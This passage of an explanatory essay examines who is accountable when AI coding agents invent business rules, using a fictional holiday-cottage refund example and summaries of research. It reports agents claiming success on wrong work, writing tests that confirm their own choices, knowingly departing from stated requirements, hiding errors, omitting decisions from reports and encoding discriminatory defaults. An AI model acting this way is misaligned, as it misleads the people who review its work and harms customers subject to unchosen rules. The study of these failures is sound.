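# Who Answers for Business Rules That AI Coding Agents Invent

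## From a software request to a rule that binds people

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code with little human direction. Businesses and public bodies use these agents to build and change the systems that take bookings, settle claims and pay benefits. People's requests to the agents are often only a sentence or two long, which is seldom enough to cover every decision the software must implement. When a request leaves out a policy, such as who gets a refund or who qualifies for a benefit, the code still needs one, and the agent often supplies it without telling anybody. Customers and claimants are then subject to a rule that nobody in the organisation chose. Deciding who must explain that rule, correct it and pay for its effects is as much a management question as a legal one.

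### The path from ticket to release

Earlier AI programming tools suggested the next few words or a single function, and a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. An agent takes on a whole task. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes how the person now sets goals and permissions beforehand and reviews the result afterwards.

The task usually arrives as a ticket, a short written request in a team's task list. A ticket is the briefest kind of specification, a statement of what software must do that can also be a full document. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes what typically follows. The agent studies the existing code in the repository (the project's store of files and their history) and can draw up a plan. It writes its changes on a branch, a separate line of work that does not affect the live product,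 and runs automated tests in its own temporary environment. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. By default the agent can access only the repository it is working in, so it cannot read a refund policy in a contract or staff handbook unless somebody has connected that source.

The agent then opens a pull request, a code change submitted for review before it joins the main code. Approval is the recorded act, by a person or a tool, that lets the pull request proceed. In GitHub's system, the developer who asked for the change cannot approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says this restriction is meant to keep the review independent. The approver may therefore never have spoken to the person who wanted the feature. After approval, somebody merges the change into the main code, and the organisation releases it to users.

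*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) divides this path into nine events: task assignment, the plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. Farrag and Saber found one vendor whose product can itself approve changes below a risk threshold the customer sets, which is why the word "whatever" appears in the definition of approval. None of the nine events is a step where someone decides a question of policy.

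### Business rules, and why code can be policy

A business rule is a condition in software that settles how an organisation treats people, money or goods, such as a refund deadline or a credit limit. The idea long predates coding agents, and its older, wider sense also covers rules that only people apply. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, published a standard on the subject in 2008. BRCommunity's *SBVR Speaks*, an introduction to that standard, defines a business rule as a "rule that is under business jurisdiction", meaning the business can enact, revise and discontinue it as it sees fit. This definition excludes the law of gravity and the rules of mathematics.

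The test helps in reading code too. Most conditions in a program concern technical matters, such as how long to wait before retrying a lost connection, and no sales manager would want a say in them. A condition deserves the name of business rule when the organisation could sensibly have chosen otherwise and somebody outside the software team gains or loses by the choice. The boundary is not always sharp. (A timeout that cancels a half-finished benefit application looks technical until someone loses a place in the queue.)

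Code applies a refund condition to every booking automatically, whereas an employee applying a refund policy from a handbook may misremember it or make an exception for a customer who is in hospital. If the printed terms state one amount and the code computes another, the customer receives the computed amount, at least until somebody complains. Some rules still need a person to apply them. BRCommunity gives the example of a car rental firm that refuses to hand a car to a customer who appears drunk, which a clerk must check because software cannot easily do so. But a limit on the number of additional drivers can run entirely in software, and for rules of that sort the code determines the policy in practice, even if the handbook differs.

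Business-rules practitioners concluded long ago that such rules should not arise by accident. The Business Rules Group insisted in its *Business Rules Manifesto* (2003) that rules be explicit, that none be assumed, and that they come from knowledgeable business people, who should be able to check them. A rule owner is the person in an organisation with authority to set a given business rule. This is rarely the programmer, and for refunds it might be the head of sales.

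### A refund rule that nobody stated

In this fictional example, a product manager at a company that rents out holiday cottages writes a ticket for its website: "let customers cancel a booking and get their money back". A coding agent produces a working cancellation page that applies the following conditions.

| Question | What the ticket settles | What the agent's code does |
|---|---|---|
| Can a customer cancel? | Yes | Allows it |
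| Does money go back? | Yes, with no amount stated | Depends on the conditions below |
| Cancellation 14 or more days ahead | Open | Full refund |
| Cancellation 7 to 13 days ahead | Open | Half refund |
| Cancellation later than that | Open | No refund |
| Promotional bookings | Open | No refund at any time |
| Repeated claims | Open | Hold on a third claim within 12 months |

A customer who has paid €400 gets all of it back by cancelling 14 days ahead, but only €200 by cancelling 13 days ahead. A customer with a promotional booking gets nothing, even when cancelling three months ahead. A family that has already cancelled twice that year has its third refund put on hold, and nothing in the ticket shows who can release it.

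A competent manager might have picked any of these conditions, but each is an invented rule, meaning a business rule in released code that no authorised person stated or chose. Approving the pull request does not by itself change this, because a programmer who approves code has usually judged only whether it works. If the head of sales had read and accepted the conditions, that would have been a decision by the rules' owner.

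An invented rule is silent when the agent did not clearly report it to the people who approved the code. The refund rule would still have been invented, but not silent, if the agent had written at the top of the pull request that refunds fall to half inside 14 days and that someone should confirm this.

Read plainly, the ticket's phrase "their money back" means all of it. If so, the agent got a stated rule wrong when it set the refund at half. But the manager may equally have assumed that the company's usual terms would apply, in which case the ticket left the amount open. Two people at the company could disagree about this in good faith, and the disagreement matters because departing from an instruction is a different failure from settling a question nobody had asked.

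### Miscoded rules, filled gaps and lost rules

A rule is miscoded when an authorised person has stated it and the code applies something else. Suppose the ticket had promised a full refund up to and including the fourteenth day before arrival, and the code required more than 14 days. Customers who cancelled on the fourteenth day would lose half their money. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar lapse by a coding agent handling tasks in a company's business software, which disregarded a policy that days off must be consecutive and then reported success. That agent was drawing up a schedule; in product code, the same lapse would recur each time the software ran. When a miscoding goes unreported, the approvers believe that the stated rule is in force. But they still have the text of the rule, and a reviewer who tests the fourteenth day will find the error.

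Read more generously, the refund example is a filled gap, where the ticket left a question open and the agent answered it in code. If the agent doesn't flag that choice, the harm is greater here, because the approvers have no text to compare with the code. The page works and the arithmetic is right, so a reviewer has to notice unprompted that there was a question to decide.

Rules can also be lost or changed when an agent rewrites old software. Suppose the company's previous booking system refunded bereaved customers in full whatever the date, and the new one has no such condition. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had the agent Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, move 12 features of a shopping mall management system from an obsolete programming language to a current one. One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, first catalogued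 160 rules in its code. They then checked whether the new code applied the same rules and left the same data in the database. Equivalence averaged 70%, with 92% for simple features and 47% for the two most complex, which calculate utility consumption and pass purchase requests through levels of approval. These results suggest that rules are lost most often in the features that have the most of them, though they measure only a first draft, since the agent had one attempt at each feature and no human correction.

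Old systems contain rules that nobody wrote down as rules. In the test systems of *AgentModernize* (2026), another paper on rewriting old software, 42 of 106 business rules were implicit, including limits on combining discounts. If a rewrite silently drops one of these rules, staff will go on assuming it still applies, and there may be no document showing that it doesn't. The first sign of the change could be a customer's complaint.

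All three failures can produce invented rules as defined above, because in each case the released code applies a condition that no authorised person chose. A filled gap is the clearest example, and the hardest to blame on anyone disobeying instructions.

### What it means to answer for a rule

Several parties contributed to the cottage company's refund conditions. The product manager wrote the ticket, and a developer approved the code. The tool provider, the company that supplies the coding agent, built the system that generated the code. The cottage company is the deploying organisation, the company or public body that puts the resulting software to use.

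Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the institutions of the European Union, but its definition of accountability fits this case well, and Farrag and Saber use it as their background for coding agents. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may only expose a failing and leave parliament to apply pressure. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens argues, the actor is merely providing information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. The cottage company, for example, could publish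 its refund code and still not have to explain it to anyone.

A coding agent is a poor fit for Bovens's role of actor, which he intended for people and organisations. An agent can produce a justification on request, but it has no obligation to a forum and cannot be fined or dismissed.

Legal liability, a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, is narrower than accountability. The courts that enforce it are one of at least five kinds of forum that Bovens lists, along with political, administrative, professional and social ones. Liability and accountability can also occur separately. The company might pay an angry customer to settle a claim without explaining anything, and the head of sales might have to defend the refund rule to the board even though it broke no law.

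The party that caused a harm is not always the one that must answer for it. Ministers, for example, answer to parliament for the acts of officials they have never met. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, who treats finding facts and causes as one part of the process, alongside judging conduct and imposing sanctions. "The AI wrote it" may therefore be a correct statement about cause without identifying who will justify the rule to the customer.

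Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The result is often a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Two kinds of record are relevant to this problem. An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who decided what, when and on what basis. Sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for a stated rule. It differs from approval, which applies to a code change and may not mention the rules in it.

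### What coding agents change

Human programmers have always filled gaps in specifications, and like AI agents, they can invent rules without telling anyone. *Business rules as the basis of an organization's information systems*, a paper on conventional software development, describes business rules as often implicit, assumed during development and buried in code. Some such rules have done serious harm, as in Colorado's public benefits system, where programmers coded eligibility rules that departed from the law.

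The volume is new, however. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, or 110 million, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The figure counts proposed changes, not lines of code. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub regards it as a minimum, since it can count only the agents it detects. The figure does not measure how many of those changes contain business rules, but even a small fraction of 110 million would be a large number.

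Agents also write code faster than organisations usually settle policy. In data from the first half of 2025, Li and colleagues found that GitHub's Copilot completed half of its pull requests within 13 minutes. One developer submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, nearly as many as the 176 they had submitted without one over three years. A programmer who spends a week on a cancellation page has time to wonder about promotional bookings and ask someone in sales, but when an agent finishes a change in 13 minutes, that conversation happens only if somebody has arranged it.

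The last difference concerns the author. If an employee coded the 14-day deadline, a manager can ask a year later why it is not ten. The employee may remember a talk with the sales team, owes the manager an honest answer, and risks discipline for refusing to give one. An agent's session ends when the task is done. GitHub concedes that decisions made while a developer works with an AI assistant in a code editor are "untracked and lost to time unless committed", and it promotes its cloud agent partly by pointing out that each step appears in commits and logs. Those logs may well preserve more than a programmer who has left the company would remember. But if the manager asks the same model a year later why the deadline is 14 days, it will interpret the code afresh rather than recall the reason, and it can't be disciplined if its interpretation is wrong.

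## How coding agents come to invent business rules

An invented rule usually starts with a request that leaves out a condition. The agent overlooks the gap, or notices it and doesn't ask, and then fills it with a plausible rule. It also writes tests, which pass because they check the code against the agent's own choice. The cottage company's half refund could go through all these stages without anything looking broken. Researchers have measured most of the stages, but usually one at a time and on test tasks, so there is better evidence of how such rules arise than of how many reach customers.

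### Requests that leave conditions out

Clients seldom state everything they want at the outset. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the omissions matter. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs that paid at least $4,000 in total on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. A second AI model, which has the complete requirements, plays the client and answers the agent's questions without volunteering anything else. The agent can ask as many questions as it likes, but only before it writes any code.

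Each task then has two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software and passes only if the software satisfies every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wanted, with 512 questions across the whole set. The runs are separate so that the questions don't give the agent hints while it codes. In an example from Li and colleagues that is close to the cottage company's case, the agent could be asked which cancellations qualify for a refund, and the tests would check how the program handles approved and unapproved cancellations.

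The experiment tested two models under three conditions to isolate the effect of missing information. The table gives the share of the 100 tasks that each model passed.

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the highest share among the nine models that went through the questioning stage. It was not tested in the other two conditions.

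A coding agent can fail a task without inventing a business rule. GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks even when it was given every requirement, so missing information cannot explain those failures. Some of the omitted details were also purely technical, such as the program's input format. An agent that gets one of these wrong fails the task but does not decide how an organisation treats its customers. The scoring is also strict, since missing one requirement out of about five is enough to fail a task.

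The results for single requirements are more informative. With no client contact, GPT-5.6 Luna's software met 37.5% of them, compared with 82.7% after questions to the client and 93.2% with the full requirements. Some of that 37.5% came from details in the request and the files, and some presumably from good guesses. For the other 62.5%, the client wanted something specific, and the software did something else or nothing. A company that gives an agent a one-line ticket and no way to ask questions is in roughly this position, although its existing code may contain more clues than the folders in these tests.

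### Why agents don't ask

SWE-Clar instructed the agents to ask about anything unclear and set no limit on questions. The agents still typically ended the conversation with only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements fully disclosed, depending on the model. They did not learn about conditions they hadn't thought to ask about.

Letting agents ask questions while they code does not obviously solve the problem. Li and colleagues also had two models alternate between questions and coding, which sounds closer to how human programmers work. The pass rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. They suspect that the agents confused earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers, but they did not test this directly. Real clients also supply details late. In the original Upwork conversations, about three in ten of the requirements missing from the first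 request emerged only after the first quarter of the exchange.

These experiments cannot show whether an agent would ask without being told to. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which tests agents on a different kind of work, routine operations jobs such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They phrased each of 69 jobs in 32 ways, varying how clearly the wording stated the action, how exactly it identified the object, and how far a mistake could spread. The agents ran without any confirmation prompts. Across five combinations of agent and model, the share of runs in which they asked a clarifying question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%.

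Uncertainty about the object reliably prompted more questions, but vagueness about the purpose did not. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, asked questions in 30% of runs when the instruction stated the purpose fully, 63% at the second-vaguest level, and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can see. If three branches match "the old one", the agent can list them and ask which to delete, but a vague purpose gives it nothing so concrete to ask about.

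The cottage company's ticket is arguably an even harder case. "Let customers cancel a booking and get their money back" doesn't sound vague, and the repository contains no list of refund policies for the manager to pick from. If this explanation is right, an agent would rarely ask about the 14-day limit. But these figures don't give a rate for business rules, because Ji and colleagues left ambiguity about policy to future work.

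The agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The choice of product mattered more. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked questions in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex agent and in 10.5% inside another agent, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions. If so, when an organisation chooses which agent to deploy, it also partly decides how many questions it will be asked, probably without knowing it.

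### How a default takes shape

An agent that doesn't ask about an unclear instruction guesses from the information it has. When an instruction in Ji and colleagues' tests named the object exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the loosest wording, the figure was 8.6%. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from the surrounding files and went ahead. An agent writing a refund rule might draw on a late-fee calculation elsewhere in the code, or on the practices of other booking sites whose code resembles the model's training data. An invented 14-day limit is hard to notice because it looks reasonable to people who have booked a holiday.

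*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* describes two defaults that were much less reasonable. The paper appeared in April 2026 and tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its success rates are out of date, but its account of individual failures is still useful. The researchers set up a fictional company in Odoo, a business system that covers sales, stock and staff, and gave an agent 20 scenarios of rising difficulty. On the ten easiest, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%.

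In one harder scenario, the company had a policy of ordering only from American vendors. The database had a country field for each vendor, but the agent ignored it and wrote a filter that treated a vendor as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. The filter would have accepted a Canadian firm called Northern Timber and rejected a Texan firm called Lone Star Supplies. This is a miscoding because the company had stated its policy, but the agent alone made up the definition of "American" that the filter used.

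In another scenario, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed that they must be in a fridge and searched the stock records for a location of that name. Finding none, it concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, but they were in the warehouse with all the others. The search code was correct but relied on an invented fact, as business rules can too. For instance, the cottage company's hold on a third refund claim makes sense only if people who cancel repeatedly tend to be cheating, which nobody at the company had claimed.

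Smaller mistakes can also change how much people pay. In January 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, described building more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, which it tested in November 2025. In its example of a mistaken business rule, a shop offers 10% off orders over $40, but the generated code might instead take 10% off each item that costs over $40. A customer buying four $15 items would then save nothing instead of $6, even though the page would load and the total would add up.

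### Why a wrong policy sets off no alarm

A misspelt field name or a missing software library stops the program with an error message. The agent reads the message, changes the code and tries again, and can do this many times in a few minutes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* describes how the business software Odoo gave an agent this kind of feedback on badly formed instructions but not on business rules. Odoo accepted an order that broke the company's purchasing policy as readily as one that followed it. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. The researchers found the mistakes only by comparing the database with the correct outcome.

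The researchers suggest that training contributes to this overconfidence. Models learn to code on tasks where passing tests and running scripts count as success, so they may come to treat code as finished once it runs. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment did not test it.

A checking program cannot find the fault in a rule the agent invented to fill a gap either, because, like a human reviewer, it has no stated rule to compare with the code. No file, log or error message contradicts the half refund. Only the head of sales knows whether it is wrong, or perhaps nobody does, if the company has never considered the question.

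Tests written by the agent make this worse. An agent that has decided on a half refund will write a test that cancels a booking 13 days ahead and expects half the money back. The test passes, which makes the rule look verified. It may also protect the rule later, because if a programmer changes the code to refund such customers in full, the test will fail and the correction will look like a bug.

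Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how far agents rely on their own tests. They drew 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects and ran ten coding agents on them. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one, and hidden tests checked the work, but the agent didn't see the results. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. On average the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. A request that built on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often.

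The agents in these chains had detailed specifications, so the results concern missed mistakes, not invented rules. An invented rule should be harder to catch, because the hidden tests could only exist where a developer had already decided the correct behaviour. It could also spread in a similar way. An agent later asked to add a cancellation email or a monthly revenue forecast would take the half refund as given, and three parts of the system would then follow a policy that nobody had set.

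Cuadron and Gupta found that agents judging finished code were right only 53% of the time. An outside signal helped more. After each failed request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, with no other details, and had one chance at a repair. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. For a business rule, somebody who knows the policy would have to send that message.

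Technical errors don't always produce a visible signal either. Columbia DAPLab found that agents repeatedly wrote code that suppressed errors to keep the application running. In one journal application, when a request for an AI summary failed, the user saw the word "Generating" indefinitely, while the error went to a console that only programmers open. Handling errors this way removes some of the evidence that might have led a person to look at the code.

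### Departing from a requirement the agent has read

Agents also break rules that the request does state. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe one way this happens. In specification satisficing, an agent considers a choice that would meet a stated requirement, then commits to another that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that seems good enough.

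The formal definition locates the reason exactly. Let *D* be the task description and *B* the premises from which the agent is working when it commits. The chosen behaviour satisfies the requirement given *B* but not given *D*. Something in *B* must therefore go beyond the description, and Wang and Zhang sort these additions into four types:

- The agent reinterprets the requirement.
- It decides that some of the situations covered will never arise.
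- It accepts a weaker version as good enough.
- It sees a conflict with another requirement and favours that one.

When working on a ticket that calls for full refunds, an agent might reason that a "full" refund can exclude the booking fee, or that the code doesn't need to handle cancellations of promotional bookings because nobody cancels them.

The main example comes from a software library that converts raw data into structured records. The task asked for a function that repairs failed fields while preserving those that had already converted correctly. The agent first considered changing only the failed fields. It then chose to merge everything, which could overwrite good data, and noted that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

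To see how common this is, Wang and Zhang interrupted agents just before they began coding and asked where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. GPT-5.6 Luna reported specification satisficing in 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The most frequent reason was reinterpretation for Luna and, for DeepSeek, that some situations would not arise.

These counts come from the agents' own reports, in reply to a message written as if from people who might revise the task, which could have encouraged an agent to find something to report. Two other AI systems labelled the replies, and a researcher settled only their disagreements. The totals also include cases in which the agent was still undecided. Without the intervention, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 47.1% of the tasks in which it had reported such a choice and 40.9% of the others, so a report did not predict failure.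 The counts show that agents often consider departing from a requirement, but not how often the departure remains in the finished code.

Simply telling the agent to review its plan for mistakes did little to help it catch these choices. The pass rate was 44.2%, against 43.4% with no review. An agent that has accepted a reason for its choice tends to accept it again. The person approving the code may never see that reason, because the agent's closing report can leave it out.

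### Rules that disappear in a rewrite

When an agent rewrites an old system, it can read all the rules in the old code, but it can still miss some. In the shopping mall migration by Alves and colleagues, the new code preserved 69% of the 160 rules they had catalogued. The agent failed on 100 items in total, counting both rules and database operations. It wrote something incorrect for six of them and left out the other 94, although it had the complete source files for each feature.

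The agent generally kept rules written as explicit checks but tended to drop those that took effect indirectly. One dropped rule was an optional setting that removed energy from a list of consumption types. Another prevented users from deleting certain codes, one of which the program read from the database at start-up. Several more were filters in the code behind a screen, away from the main business logic. A rule's location seems to have mattered more than the feature's complexity. The agent kept 83% of the rules in the simplest features and 85% in those of medium difficulty, most of which had their rules in well-organised files.

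By leaving out the approval step, the agent in effect introduced a rule that purchase requests need no manager's consent. In the old system, if a mall had turned on levels of authorisation, a request stayed pending until the responsible managers had received an email and agreed to it. The new code saved every request as open and sent no email.

A second engineer who checked the same 160 rules agreed with the first on 149 of them. Most of the disagreements concerned rules that were only partly implemented. For example, the agent had written a check that no two mobile devices share an identification number, but the functions that add and edit devices never called it. Anyone searching the new code for that rule would find the check and could easily conclude that the rule was enforced.

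### Rules that discriminate

Some defaults that models choose treat people differently by sex, race, age or family background. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests for this in code. The model first sees an example function that scores a candidate on relevant qualifications only. It must then complete a similar function, given the opening lines and a list of attributes that mixes relevant ones, such as skills, with sensitive ones, such as race. The benchmark covers 540 occupations, 320 college subjects and 95 medical treatments. A program reads the finished code and records how many points each group gains or loses. Its results matched human annotators' 96% of the time.

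Du and colleagues calculate a fairness score as *R* + *E* − *RE*. *R* is the share of answers that leave out the sensitive attributes, and *E* measures how evenly the remaining answers treat the groups, with 1 meaning perfectly even. A model can therefore reach the maximum score of 1 either by never using the attributes or by using them without favouring any group. GPT-4o scored 0.86 on writing functions.

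A fairly high average like this can hide particular rules. The 11 models tested tended to avoid gender bias, which researchers have studied heavily. But in college admissions, most models gave extra points to applicants whose parents had a PhD or a high income, without being told to. In medical treatment, most favoured women and Black patients, so the preferences did not always run towards advantaged groups.

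Reasoning in writing before coding can make a model's programs less biased, but the effect varies greatly from model to model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested nine models with and without reasoning on FairCoder's hiring, admissions and medical tasks. They counted a program as biased if it gave different points to different groups. Reasoning cut the average share of biased programs from 0.64 to 0.40. For Qwen3-32B the share fell from 0.56 to 0.07, while for the smaller Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Medical tasks still had the highest share with reasoning, at 0.54.

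Part of the drop in bias may come from worse code, since a badly written program may contain fewer discriminatory rules simply because it contains fewer working rules of any kind. An automatic measure of code quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59 on average, and some of the models with the largest drops in bias also had large drops in quality. Qwen3-32B's quality score fell from 0.83 to 0.47, and CodeLlama-7B's from 0.47 to 0.14. Sun and colleagues did not separate this effect from a real reduction in bias.

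The model also sometimes stated good intentions in its reasoning but did not follow them in the code. In one case it wrote that it should be cautious about bias, which would have reassured a reviewer who read only the reasoning, but then it produced a function that gave a point to any applicant who was male or belonged to a minority.

These results have two important limits. The models in Sun and colleagues' experiments had between 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they were much smaller than the leading models behind commercial coding agents. The prompts also listed the sensitive attributes among the function's inputs, which could have led a model to use them. Real databases often hold a customer's age or sex, but an agent working from a ticket would not usually receive a list that singles out those fields.

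Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, and varied the hint. They had it write functions that classify people as good or bad credit risks, and ran the functions on the records of 1,000 people. They then changed one attribute at a time in people's records. A function counted as biased if the change altered the result for more than 10% of people.

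When the prompt told the model to use all nine attributes, 62% of the functions were biased by sex. When the prompt let it choose the essential attributes, the figure fell to 21%, but the share biased by age rose from 85% to 94%. Lenders may have lawful reasons to consider age, and Chen and colleagues treat only sex as a protected attribute for this dataset. But the model chose on its own how much age should count, and a lender that released such a function without reading it would apply that choice to every applicant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are not a guide to how often current agents do the same.

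## Why approval before release can miss the rule

Before the half-refund rule reaches a customer of the cottage company, it passes through the agent's summary, the tests, a review and the merge. Someone could stop it at any step. But at these points people mostly see evidence that the code works, and code can work even if the agent invented its refund policy.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

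The approver first reads the agent's description of the pull request. For the cancellation page, it might read "Added cancellations with refund handling; all tests pass". The description is true, but it leaves out the 14-day limit, the half refund and the hold on third claims.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn about an agent's work from its reports. Their benchmark, CTXGAP, released in October 2026, has 37 coding tasks, each based on a real issue in an open-source Python project. The agent received four instructions in turn: investigate, implement a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each step, an AI model picked out facts from the full session record, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks, and wrote questions about them. An AI reader then answered the same 4,799 questions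 from different material, with half credit for partly correct answers.

| Who answered | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Separate reader | Everything still visible by scrolling back through the terminal | 73.6% |
| Separate reader | The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself | Its own session so far | 93.6% |

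Faulty fixes were not the main cause of the 40.7-point gap between the reports and the full record. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap was still 34.8 points at the end, just after the user had asked about remaining risks.

The agent could answer nearly every question, but a supervisor had to know what to ask. In one session on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent worked out that a password change could cause a server error for some users when they next used another device. Its reports did not convey this, and a supervisor could have asked about the problem only if they already suspected it. The cottage company's approver could also ask what a customer gets for cancelling 13 days ahead, but has no reason to unless they suspect a sliding scale.

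Two people examined a sample of 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. They attributed most of the gap (55.4% and 59.2%, respectively) to facts that were "mentioned but insufficient", meaning that the agent had raised the subject without enough detail to answer the question. They attributed 42.1% and 33.7% to facts that the agent had not mentioned at all. In one case, the agent reported testing with a fake version of a database program but didn't say that it had written two test scripts with different jobs.

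Xu and colleagues then took 99 possible cases of this kind and added a bare mention of the missing fact to the report. Scores did not detectably change (−0.2 points), and the reports had mostly shown that the subject existed already. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 18.9 points over the bare mention, but the researchers chose that evidence with the correct answers in view, so the gain is probably larger than an ordinary report could achieve. "Refund handling" is a bare mention, and the head of sales would need a specific rule to object to, such as "Customers who cancel 7 to 13 days ahead get half their money back."

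Better writing helps somewhat. Reports rewritten at about the same length by a writer who had the full record scored about eight points higher than the originals. Telling the writer which kinds of facts reports tend to omit made no further detectable difference.

These questions concern facts about the task, not business rules specifically, so CTXGAP doesn't measure how often agents fail to disclose refund limits. Some cover details, such as script names, that a supervisor may not need. But the gap was 36.1 points among questions that two AI models both rated relevant to a supervisor's decisions, and 39.8 points when a different model made all the measurements. The sample was not random and contained relatively few hard tasks. Agents might disclose invented rules more often than these facts, since a refund limit fits in one sentence, or less often, since an agent can't report a choice it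 hasn't noticed making.

### What passing tests add

Below the summary, the approver sees a row of green ticks from the automated checks. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), such ticks show that the program builds, the existing tests pass, and the code follows the style rules. They don't show whether the tests are sufficient or the code does what anyone intended. At the cottage company, one of the ticks is for a test the agent wrote itself, which checks that a customer who cancels 13 days ahead gets half back.

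The summary and the tests therefore come from the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, calls automated testing problematic when AI agents write both the product code and its tests. *From prompt rules to failing tests* describes sessions in which agents broke a project's architecture rules, yet their code passed every functional test and the sessions ended with clean summaries. Those rules were technical, but a refund rule could go unnoticed in the same way.

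Romanchuk and Bondar argue, without data, that adding more checks can reduce understanding. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time will rely on whatever is easiest to read, and a green tick is easier to read than code. This argument is hard to apply to ordinary bugs, because more checks do catch more of the errors they test for. It is more persuasive for an invented rule, because the extra ticks contain no information about refund policy, yet a busy reviewer may still stop reading after seeing them.

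### What reviewers catch

A careful reviewer might find that the code counts days in the wrong time zone, or that a refund fails when a card has expired. The 14-day limit is harder to question, because a number the agent made up looks the same in code as one the head of sales chose.

Code review spreads knowledge, trains newcomers and keeps a team aware of changes, as well as finding faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes these purposes in its summary of earlier research. The work is demanding, and the size and layout of a change affect how many defects reviewers find. Reviewers also have little time. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week on review. Many expected AI to take over routine checks while people concentrated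 on architecture and business logic. That would help with invented rules, provided the reviewers know the business's policies.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed the histories of public GitHub projects and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that developers merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, which had held steady at about 14%. On this measure, people have become more careful with agents' code.

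Developers merged agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent-written change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. GitHub bars developers from approving changes they requested, but this doesn't help where a project allows merging without approval. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work. For invented rules, the second reading seems better, because a developer who wrote a vague ticket is likely to overlook the same question again when reviewing the code.

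Faster merging has not obviously produced more bugs. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 9,428 agent-written pull requests from popular Python projects up to November 2025. Developers had merged 7,293 of them. The researchers compared 2,275 merged changes by agents with as many by people and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. But researchers usually identify these bugs from later fixes. If everyone took a half refund for company policy, nobody would fix it, so it would not appear in the count.

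### The merge, and the loss at Moonwell

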